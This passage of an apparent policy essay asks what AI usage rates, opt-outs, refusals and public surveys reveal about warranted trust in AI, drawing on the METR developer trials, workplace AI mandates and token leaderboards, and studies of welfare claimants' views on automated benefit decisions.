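The word "solely" also excludes many systems. If a caseworker approves each award, the article may not apply, even if she has little time to review it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that people may "rubber stamp" what a computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice reduced this problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly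 on it.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. This reading protects people who would never have filled in an opt-out form, but it means an evaluator has no refusals to count.

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-24-10, which briefly required US federal agencies to let people conveniently opt out of AI that affects their rights in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. It exempted AI used only to detect fraud, and agencies could obtain waivers. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply.

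In April 2025 the budget office replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has no general duty to offer an opt-out. For "high-impact" AI, it instead requires agencies to give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, so federal policy moved from what Hirschman called exit to what he called voice.

California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about housing, lending, jobs and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. People can generally opt out, but a business does not have to allow this if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses also do not have to offer an opt-out for some decisions about hiring, pay and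 the allocation of work. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not help someone whose housing benefit comes from a public agency.

California lets a business replace a right to refuse with a right to appeal, but the two produce different evidence. A claimant can refuse before the system decides anything, without having to show that it made a mistake. She can appeal only after the decision, and will do so only if she suspects an error and thinks challenging it is worthwhile. An appeal may correct her award, but she still has to use the system.

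### When people cannot easily go back

A legal right to refuse is of little use if the alternative is gone. The hospital that let its typists go could let doctors opt out of the transcription software, but it would have nobody to type for them. Even where people could still work without a system, they may be so used to it that a fair comparison is no longer possible. Two trials by METR show how this can happen.

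Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent.

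Even when people can easily refuse a tool, their choices can be uninformative if they misjudge what they would gain or lose by refusing. Developers who think a tool makes them faster will presumably choose it even if it actually slows them down, so an evaluator who offered them a free choice would wrongly conclude that AI was helping.

That trial used tools from early 2025. METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). The 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks. Those who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time (confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

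METR thinks the real gains were probably larger than the trial measured, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which the trial prohibited AI.

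For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 25 percent of her time overall. If she withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will include only two of those and five of the others, and the estimated saving falls to about 14 percent.

METR attributes the developers' reluctance to work without AI mainly to higher expectations of what it can do, and says that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. If the tools had improved enough to justify those expectations, it was sensible to want to keep them. But habit may also have played a part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An evaluator who sees only that people refuse to give up a tool cannot tell whether they refuse because it has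 become excellent or because they have grown dependent on it.

METR is considering other methods, including shorter trials with higher pay and better questionnaires. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI (METR, May 2026). It asked about value as well as speed because AI changes which tasks people take on. Surveys can include people who won't work without AI, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong by 39 percentage points in the first trial.

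Relying on a system can also change how well people perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

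The 6-point drop had a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The doctors may have become less attentive or less skilled after getting used to the AI's help. However, the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

If dependence did cause the decline, a later comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. Suppose doctors who use AI find adenomas in 26 percent of examinations. An evaluator who compares this with their current rate without AI, 22.4 percent, will conclude that the AI helps. But their rate before the AI was introduced was 28.4 percent, so its introduction has made them worse. Offering patients an examination without AI would not solve this, because their doctor's unaided performance would already have declined.

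An organisation can avoid much of this problem by measuring how well people work before it introduces a system, and by keeping a small, randomly chosen share of the work outside the system from the first day. The hospital, for example, could have kept typists for a tenth of its dictation. This would have cost money every year, but the hospital would still have been able to compare the system with typists and to return to typists if necessary.

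### Who has to do the refusing

Critics object that individual opt-outs burden the people least able to handle them. A claimant who wants to refuse the housing portal has to find out that she can, judge whether a caseworker would treat her better, and risk annoying an agency that controls her rent money. Confident claimants with time to spare are more likely to manage this. If they leave the portal, the agency loses the people who would have complained most effectively, and those who remain may get worse service.

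The English data offer limited evidence against this objection. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between a GP practice's opt-out rate and the deprivation of its area. But they could not see who opted out within each practice, so better-off patients in poor areas might account for many of the opt-outs. Asking a benefit agency for special treatment might also seem to put a person's income at risk, which opting out of data sharing does not.

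Offering the alternative to randomly chosen claimants meets part of the objection, because the agency has to find those claimants and explain the alternative to them. It can phone people who do not reply, provide an interpreter and check whether poorer or disabled claimants accept less often. If the results show that the portal serves some group badly, the agency can fix it for everyone in that group, including people who never received an offer.

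Others would give people a collective say. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that communities should help set the aims and acceptable risks of the systems that affect them. They contrast this with individual rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, and propose bodies such as local AI councils. They also warn of "participation-washing", where an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power.

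A council of claimants could decide how the agency must respond to a refusal rate, though it would not produce that rate itself. For instance, it could have the power to suspend the portal if more than a fifth of the people offered a caseworker accept, with that threshold set before the first letters go out.

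## What usage figures show when use is required

When an organisation requires people to use an AI system, its usage figures lose most, but not quite all, of their value as evidence of trust. A small probability model shows what evidence remains.

### A model of one person's decision

The numbers here are only an illustration. A company has bought an AI assistant, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. If employees were free to choose, 90 percent would use a good assistant and 40 percent would use a bad one. The evaluator sees one employee using it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then puts the chance that the assistant is good at

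0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40) = 69 percent

Now suppose the company makes the assistant compulsory, and 95 percent of the employees who would rather not use it give in. If w is the share who would use it willingly and c is the share of the unwilling who comply, then

usage = w + (1 − w) × c

This gives 99.5 percent for a good assistant and 97 percent for a bad one.

| | Use if good | Use if bad | Chance it is good after one person uses it | Chance it is good after one person refuses |
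|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 95% of the unwilling comply | 99.5% | 97% | 50.6% | 14% |

Under the mandate, the evaluator learns almost nothing from seeing one employee use the assistant. She would have to see about 32 employees in a row use it to learn as much as she would from one user who was free to refuse.

Under the mandate, a refusal is still as strong a sign of a bad assistant as it was before. The mandate cuts the refusal rate from 10 to 0.5 percent for a good assistant and from 60 to 3 percent for a bad one, so a refusal is still six times as likely if the assistant is bad. But refusals are now rare. Even with a bad assistant, only about one in 33 employees would refuse.

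Counting more employees does not help an employer judge an assistant's quality without an accurate estimate of the compliance rate, the share of unwilling employees who use it anyway. Among 10,000 employees, the model predicts about 50 refusals if the assistant is good and 300 if it is bad, a difference that chance is unlikely to obscure. But this prediction assumes a compliance rate of 95 percent. If the rate were about 99.2 percent, a bad assistant would also produce 50 refusals and reach 99.5 percent usage. An error of about four percentage points in estimating the compliance rate is therefore enough to hide the whole difference in quality.

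The model also assumes that compliance does not depend on quality, but people may resist more when a tool makes their work worse. If only 90 percent of the unwilling complied when the assistant was bad, a refusal would be twelve times as likely with a bad assistant as with a good one. Managers may also push hardest where adoption is lagging, which could be where the tool is worst. If that pressure raised compliance to 99.2 percent with the bad assistant and left it at 95 percent with the good one, refusals would be equally common with both and would no longer be evidence of quality.

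### Pressure that nobody has measured

Employers rarely know how strong the pressure to use AI is, partly because much of it isn't a formal rule. At Block, the company behind the payment service Square, the pressure is explicit. Chief executive Jack Dorsey requires every employee to use generative AI daily and has made this part of performance evaluations, according to Jordamøn (2026). The consulting firm Accenture began tracking how often its senior staff log in to its AI tools each week, and told them that usage would be a "visible input" in promotion discussions.

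At Amazon the pressure was less direct. Engineers there said in 2025 that using AI was technically optional but had become necessary to meet the output goals used in their performance reviews (TechSpot, *Like an assembly line*, citing the New York Times). Someone looking only for a written mandate would have classed these engineers as free to refuse.

Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon has since set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. In the model, a good assistant would exceed that target without any pressure on developers, but a bad one would also reach it if two thirds of the unwilling developers gave in to pressure. That seems plausible when people are worried about their next review.

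A weekly figure also counts people who use the tool but wish they didn't have to. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) describes Dina, a software developer in New York whom Amazon expects to use its coding tool, Kiro. She said Kiro often produced flawed code, which she then had to correct or throw away. She described this as "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". Her experience shows how a tool's faults can increase its use, since each failed attempt may lead to another prompt. One developer's experience cannot establish how good Kiro is.

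### Inflated token counts

Besides counting users, some companies counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Token counts look more informative than logins because they vary so much between people, but they are very easy to inflate, a practice employees soon called "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon had an internal leaderboard, Kirorank, that scored staff on their activity on Kiro. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but this evidently did not remove the pressure, because several of them thought managers looked anyway.

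Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026 over concerns about wasted computing costs, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The company said the dashboard had never been a formal or approved tool, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes a fairly new Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security. The engineer told him about asking the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, and having it prototype features that the engineer never meant to build. The engineer did this to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top the company's ranking.

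At Salesforce, a program on engineers' computers showed how much they had spent on AI and the minimum the company expected, which was then $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. A separate tool let them look up any colleague's spending. Many checked what their peers spent and aimed slightly above the average. If every engineer spent 5 percent more each month than the previous month's average, spending would rise by 80 percent in a year even if the tools did not improve.

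When employees inflate their usage, heavy use can be more common with a bad assistant than with a good one. In the model, suppose that 20 percent of willing users are heavy users because the assistant helps them, while 30 percent of the unwilling employees who comply run up tokens to protect themselves. With 95 percent compliance, about 21 percent of employees would be heavy users of a good assistant and 25 percent would be heavy users of a bad one. An evaluator who took heavy use as a good sign would prefer the worse product. This shows only that such a reversal is possible, because nobody has published the real shares and some people who inflate their counts may like the tool.

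### Meta's ranking

An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely puts the total at 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top-ranked employee used roughly 281 billion, about 400 times the average, according to *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Nobody reads or types on that scale, so nearly all of it must have come from software agents working on their own, and figures like this mostly reflect how long people left their agents running.

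Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. But engineers at Meta told Gergely that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts, which colleagues could read. A high token count therefore didn't show whether the use was productive, and an evaluator had to read the prompts to find out. The leaderboard came down soon after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it.

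One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted more usage all along, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If that is right, the leaderboard achieved its purpose by raising usage, but that purpose was unrelated to finding out whether the tools were any good.

Low usage counts can also mislead. Meta announced in May 2026 that it would cut nearly 8,000 jobs, and 26 employees sued in July. According to Huxiu, citing Reuters, they allege that Meta relied on measures of productivity and token use to decide whom to lay off, and that the system kept recording while people were on sick or parental leave, which lowered their scores. Meta denies wrongdoing and says people made the decisions. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs, and the dispute awaits arbitration.

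An evaluator has to separate people who refused a tool from people who were absent. In the model, 3 percent of staff refuse a bad assistant when compliance is 95 percent. If another 3 percent were on leave that month and the company counted them as non-users, half of the apparent refusals would be absences.

### When an employer asks for refusals

Refusals remain informative when use is required, so an employer who wants to know whether a tool works should make them safe to report. Amazon took a step towards this in October 2026 with a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as token usage and adoption "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. The memo tells engineers whose work does not benefit from AI that this is "a finding, not a failing", and that they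 should write down why, share it with colleagues and take it to their manager.

A company learns far more from a written reason for not using the assistant than from a missing login. In the model, a refusal shows only that one person was unwilling, whereas an engineer might explain in a note that the assistant invents functions in an old programming language that only her team uses. The company can check that claim, then fix the problem or exempt the team.

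The same memo advises managers to look at the tenth of their engineers or teams who use AI least, to understand why they are not using it effectively. It adds that people who neither adopt AI nor increase their output are falling behind. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that Amazon welcomes negative findings but also counts the people who opt out. An engineer with a legitimate complaint about the tool has to decide whether her manager will treat her as a source of information or as a problem. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions, so the engineer has to guess.

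Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that five of the 58 companies where Anthropic held interviews had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. An employer may have good reasons for such dismissals, but they also remove evidence of refusal from the usage figures. If a company of 1,000 has a bad assistant and dismisses the 30 people who refuse to use it, its usage rate rises from 97 to 100 percent. The other 970 employees, having seen the dismissals, are also less likely to refuse the next tool.

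Terkowitz defends the flawed measures by saying they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It was reasonable for Amazon to check this, and the correlation is a reason not to treat usage as pure noise. But the most capable teams may have adopted AI first, in which case usage would correlate with output even if the tools added little.

Comparing each employee's output with her own earlier output rules out differences in talent between employees as an explanation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the company's own staff and found that the same employee's output rose as she adopted new AI tools. Other things may have changed at the same time, such as her experience or her projects, and Anthropic sells the tools in question. Still, this is much better evidence than a leaderboard. A company that requires AI use could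 collect it if employees adopted the tools at different times, but not if everyone had to start on the same day.

### The case for making people try

Defenders of mandates can reasonably reply that the model assumes a free choice reflects quality, but people can't judge a tool they have never used. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, although he thought Amazon's incentives sounded unhealthy. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, concludes that the harms of token leaderboards largely outweigh their benefits, but accepts that the leaderboards can get hesitant developers to experiment.

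The best evidence for the defenders is a field experiment that Jiankun Sun describes in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. An online education company had an algorithm that helped its salespeople match teachers with leads, or potential students, to increase sign-ups after a trial. The salespeople distrusted it and mostly used it on unpromising leads, keeping their own methods for the important ones. Few of the unpromising leads would have bought anything anyway, so the algorithm seemed to perform poorly, which reinforced the salespeople's distrust.

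Sun and her colleagues had some of the staff use the algorithm on all kinds of leads for a trial period. Afterward, those staff used it almost 16 percent more than a control group did. The effect did not fade, and it appeared among both heavy and light prior users. Those staff also became more likely to use the algorithm for promising leads.

Among the staff who had to use the algorithm, those whose sales rose more during the trial tended to be more likely to keep using it afterwards. The control group showed no such pattern. If the forced period had only created a habit, there would be no obvious reason for it to be stronger in people who had done well. This bears directly on warranted trust because their later choices seem to have responded to the results they saw, although a salesperson can have a good month by luck and credit the algorithm for it.

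A mandate can make people's later free choices more informative. Suppose that before anyone has tried an assistant, 40 percent of employees would use it whether it is good or bad. One person's use would then be no evidence of its quality. If a compulsory month taught people enough to bring the rates to the model's 90 percent for a good assistant and 40 percent for a bad one, one person's voluntary use afterwards would raise an even prior that the assistant is good to 69 percent. The defenders' argument therefore supports a mandate with an end date, and evaluators should look at usage after that date, because usage during the compulsory period is still uninformative. A permanent mandate like Block's never produces those later figures.

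This works for the engineer, who sees the assistant's results every day, but it would do little for the housing claimant, who sees perhaps one award a year, even if the agency later reopened its paper route.

### The message that comes with the tool

Managers influence usage by how they present a tool as well as by whether they require it. In the Stanford Engineering podcast interview *The future of AI at work*, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and technology at Stanford, describes his team's research at a corporate law firm that had introduced a language model for paralegals. Managers in one division presented the model purely as a way to work faster. When it first produced a wrong contract clause, people there took this as proof that it was no good. Managers in another division presented it as a way to take on more complex work, and the paralegals there tried to understand why it made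 mistakes and shared what they learned.

Karunakaran's explanation is that talk of efficiency makes people wonder what will happen to them once they are more efficient. Paralegals who can do twice the work may expect the firm to need half as many of them. In his team's studies, some people who did not trust management's intentions would not even log on.

Both divisions had the same software, so its quality cannot explain why they behaved differently. Usage changed with the message, which is rough evidence that usage is a poor indicator of warranted trust. The divisions may have differed in other ways, and Karunakaran was not studying formal mandates. But a mandate with an efficiency message would probably get people to log on without getting them to explore the software. Usage would then be high even among people with the attitude he calls "one strike and you're out".

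### Depth and variety of use

If a mandate only requires people to open a tool, what they do with it afterwards may still be informative. DeLone and McLean consider use a pertinent measure only when it is voluntary, and in this case only part of the use would meet that condition.

Shopify, an online shopping company, is the most encouraging example. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talks to the heaviest users to find out what they are doing. An employee who was merely using up tokens would have to explain that to him in person. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When an employee's spending jumps within a day, the company now cuts off her access until she confirms that she meant to spend that much. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own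 systems.

Thawar also found that developers' cost per token was more useful to look at than their total spending. Developers with a high cost per token turned out to be doing in-depth work. This could stop being true if Shopify announced a prize for the highest cost per token, since anyone can choose the most expensive model for a simple question. The measure is useful for deciding which developers to talk to, and those conversations provide most of the evidence.

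Amazon has adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to inflate than a token count because a prototype that nobody wants would not count as useful code. But an engineer could still have the assistant write code that she would have written as quickly by hand, so the measure can show that AI was used in useful work without showing that it improved the work. Another possible sign of quality is whether she overrides the assistant when it is wrong.

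Variety may be the hardest of these to fake. An employee who only wants to meet a quota has no reason to find a second purpose for the tool. If engineers under the same mandate began using an assistant for testing and then for documentation without being asked, each new use would be closer to a free choice than the first. The evaluator could apply the model only to those uses. She would have to watch for managers who start rewarding variety.

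Conaway argues that company-wide token totals are meaningless and individual scores are harmful, and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or type of task instead. This would show, for example, whether people use the assistant constantly for one kind of task and avoid it for another, and it would give individuals less reason to inflate their counts. Conaway recommends judging whether AI has improved the work by outcomes such as how often teams have to redo code.

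Even a measure of depth covers only the person using the tool. Anthropic's interviewees used the phrase "Claude grenade" for what happens when an enthusiast sends the IT department a seven-page instruction written by AI. It takes seconds to send and perhaps a quarter of an hour to decipher. The sender's usage figures look excellent, but nobody's figures include the time the IT department spends deciphering the instruction.

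### Watched workers and hidden use

Anthropic conducted the 66 interviews with employees and managers for *Working with AI* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers and that the researchers chose them for range, not to represent the economy. The findings therefore show what can happen in a workplace but not how often it does.

Some of those companies now use AI to monitor the people who use AI. Huxiu describes a supervisor who starts each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and who can ask at once why someone slowed down in a particular hour. An engineering executive said that people used to have to make their work understandable to their boss, and now have to make it understandable to the boss's AI agent too. According to the headline of Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was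 to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

Closer monitoring gives an evaluator more data but makes that data less reliable. People probably comply more under closer monitoring because refusals are easier to spot, and they also have a reason to adjust whatever behavior is being recorded.

Employees may make their AI use look higher or lower than it is. One executive found that staff would not tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. When two partners at a law firm called in Mark, a legal assistant, he thought he was about to lose his job. They wanted to know how he got AI to draft such good letters, but he preferred to keep his method to himself. The interviews suggest that employees hide such gains because most of the benefit goes to the company. Among the AI applications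 whose gains people could describe, 55 percent had increased the company's output and 19 percent had cut its costs. Only 7 percent had benefited employees directly, including 1 percent that gave them more rest.

People who gain a lot from AI have a reason to understate their use, while people who gain little have a reason to use more tokens than they need. If both happen in the same company, its records will understate the difference between a tool that helps and one that doesn't. The evidence for the two habits comes mostly from different workplaces, so we don't know how often they occur together. Where they do, an employer could make its figures more accurate by letting staff keep some of the time they save, which would give them less reason to hide their use.

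### Using AI without trusting it

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they trust the AI they use, which usage records don't show. *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey run by a company that sells workplace AI, found that 87 percent of digital workers use AI at work and 75 percent say it makes them more productive. According to a report from DORA, the research programme for which Conaway writes, about 30 percent of software developers trust AI output only "a little" or "not at all".

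These surveys covered different people, so subtracting one figure from the other isn't valid. But if both figures held for a single group of workers, at least 17 percent of them would be using AI they hardly trusted, because 87 and 30 add up to 17 more than 100. The overlap could be as high as 30 percent.

People may also use AI they don't trust without being required to. A developer, for example, may choose an assistant she distrusts because she can test its code and even a flawed draft saves her some typing. To find out how much of the gap between use and trust comes from pressure, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they use AI, whether they trust it and what would happen if they stopped. If distrustful users were much more common among people who expected a penalty for stopping, the mandate would probably be the reason they continued. Repeating the questions every year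 would show whether the gap was growing, and whether it grew only where people had no choice.

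## Whether surveys reach the people who are bound

A survey of employees about an AI tool mostly reaches people who have to work with it, but a survey of the public about a benefit system mostly reaches people who don't claim the benefit and so can't be wrongly refused it. Experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom suggest that claimants and non-claimants think differently about such systems, so an agency may not be able to learn what its claimants think from a general poll.

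### How claimants' views differ

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people whether a public servant or an AI program should decide a benefit claim. In the US study, the public servant took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. Participants rated all 36 combinations of speed and wrongful rejections on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

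The UK study was about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people. It used 20 combinations, with a public servant who took four weeks. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. In both studies, they randomly chose some participants to answer for themselves and asked the rest to answer as the other group would.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
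| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' willingness to accept the AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' estimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' estimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

Claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI in every combination. Non-claimants in the UK misjudged claimants' willingness even though they earned £0.03 for each guess within five points of the correct average. Those who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess detectably better. An agency therefore can't safely ask sympathetic outsiders to speak for its claimants.

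The gap between the groups was small, however. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the UK answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap, so many claimants must have been more willing to accept the AI than many non-claimants were. The US results are also exploratory because Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan had not registered their predictions in advance, as they acknowledge in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. They did register their predictions for the UK study, and the results supported their prediction that non-claimants would misjudge claimants.

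The published version adds a third study, which counts against the idea that claimants are warier because they have more to lose from a wrongful rejection. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave wrongful rejections about 9 percent less weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. A survey limited to speed and accuracy would not reveal what these are.

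The researchers told some UK participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences either. The standardised effect was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07, so any real effect was probably small. This result concerns only preferences, and an appeal route may still correct many errors.

### A minority inside an average

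The error from using a population average in place of claimants' own answers follows from simple arithmetic:

population average − claimants' average = (1 − claimants' share) × gap between the groups

In the US study, claimants made up 21 percent of those who answered for themselves, so the average overstated claimants' willingness by 0.79 × 5.9, or about 4.7 points. The smaller the claimants' share, the closer the average comes to what everyone else thinks.

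The average is even less useful for detecting problems. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 5,000 claim housing benefit. At first, 70 percent of non-claimants and 30 percent of claimants say they trust the benefit system, for an average of 68 percent. After a faulty update, the system refuses hundreds of valid claims, and trust among claimants falls to 10 percent. The average falls only to 67 percent. If the city surveys 1,000 adults before and after the update, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the city will probably miss the drop.

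Now suppose the software works well, but a critical news story lowers trust among non-claimants from 70 to 62 percent. The average falls by nearly 8 points, although nobody's award has changed. The score would change a lot after the news story and hardly at all after hundreds of wrongful refusals, which is close to the opposite of what warranted trust requires. Trust also requires a perceived risk, so most answers in such a poll may not measure trust at all.

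The city could improve its surveys without adding any questions. Its sample of 1,000 would include about 50 claimants. If the city reported their answers separately, the fall from 30 to 10 percent would just exceed the margin of error of about 15 points. Recruiting 500 claimants for each survey would reduce that margin to about 5 points.

### People whom a survey of claimants misses

A survey of claimants can still leave out the people a system has harmed most. The UK study identified claimants by asking whether they received Universal Credit. Someone whose application the government had wrongly refused would have answered no, so the researchers would have counted her as a non-claimant.

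Suppose 8,600 people are entitled to a benefit, and the agency wrongly refuses 600 of them. Of the 8,000 who receive it, 75 percent trust the system, compared with 10 percent of those refused. If the number of wrongful refusals doubles to 1,200, a survey of recipients will still show 75 percent, because the agency doesn't survey the people it refuses. Among everyone entitled to the benefit, trust would fall from about 70 to 66 percent.

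Recruitment also affects whom a survey reaches. Dong and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so all their participants could use a computer or phone well enough to fill in a long questionnaire. Halliday, Meers and Tomlinson, in *Procedural Legitimacy Logics within the Digital Welfare State*, recruited 19 Universal Credit claimants through social media, chiefly Facebook. They had good reason not to recruit through charities, which would have produced a sample of people who had sought advice. But they acknowledge that their method over-represents people with internet access, who probably find a digital benefit easier to use.

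Recruiting people through support organisations has its own bias. In *Building relationships of trust*, Young, Scullion and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 60 military veterans on Universal Credit, whom they found through armed forces charities and other support organisations. This reached people whom an online panel would probably miss, but 90 of the 108 veterans in the wider project reported a mental health condition, so their experiences can't show how common a problem is among all claimants.

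Unlike these researchers, an agency has a list of everyone who applied. It could sample survey respondents from that list, as an auditor would, including people who were refused or who abandoned their applications. It would need to contact people by letter and phone as well as through the portal, since a survey inside the portal cannot reach anyone who failed to log in.

### Scores from the start of a rollout

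The timing of a survey can matter as much as who takes it. In most rollouts, the public first hears that a system will be faster and cheaper, and learns about its drawbacks later, if at all.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how much descriptions of AI's advantages and problems affect trust. The researchers surveyed 1,198 people in the UK, recruited to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how the government might process tax returns, approve welfare benefits and assess defendants for bail. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions. One described work by human officials, including its delays and inconsistencies, and another described an AI system and its advantages. The other three began with the same advantages and added a problem: the government could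 no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it made them.

After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
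| AI with benefits, but government depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Efficiency raised trust by half a point but also made people feel they had less control. When people read about any of the three problems, trust fell below the level for human officials, and they felt much less in control. Between 66 and 70 percent of these readers wanted the government to use less AI.

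The results for welfare alone were weaker in some respects. The benefits of AI raised trust by 0.67 points. Only opacity pushed trust significantly below its level for human officials, by 0.40 points. The smaller falls for dependence and for the lack of a workable appeal could have been due to chance. All three problems still made people feel much less in control, by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

These descriptions were far from neutral. The one about welfare appeals described overwhelmed staff who approve most AI decisions without meaningful review, and a complaints process too demanding for most disadvantaged people. Anyone who believed this had good reason to trust the government less. The experiment therefore shows that trust can depend heavily on whether people have heard about a system's weaknesses, not that the public is irrationally hostile to AI.

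The result for appeals doesn't necessarily conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that mentioning an appeal route made no significant difference. One study measured views on who should decide a claim, and the other measured trust in the government. A promise that people can appeal is also much less vivid than an account of appeals that fail. People may give little credit for a formal right to appeal but react strongly when they learn that it doesn't work.

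Suppose an agency measures public trust for the first time a month after launching its benefit portal, when people have heard only that claims now take days instead of weeks. Its score corresponds to the second row of the experiment's table. Two years later, people may have learned that caseworkers can no longer check the software's decisions, and trust may be a full point lower. The agency might conclude that the portal has got worse, though it may have had the same weaknesses from the start.

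The delay would be harmful because dependence grows in the meantime. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers on the strength of a high early score may learn what the public really thinks only when it can no longer go back. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". They could not observe it directly, since their participants responded to imaginary systems within minutes of reading about them. Real opinions may change more slowly or less.

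The agency could reduce the risk by running a similar experiment before it dismisses anyone. It could give half its respondents an accurate account of how the portal makes decisions, how claimants can appeal and how many staff could still do the work by hand. If trust were much lower in that half, the high score in the other half would depend on people not knowing these facts.

### What claimants mean when they comply

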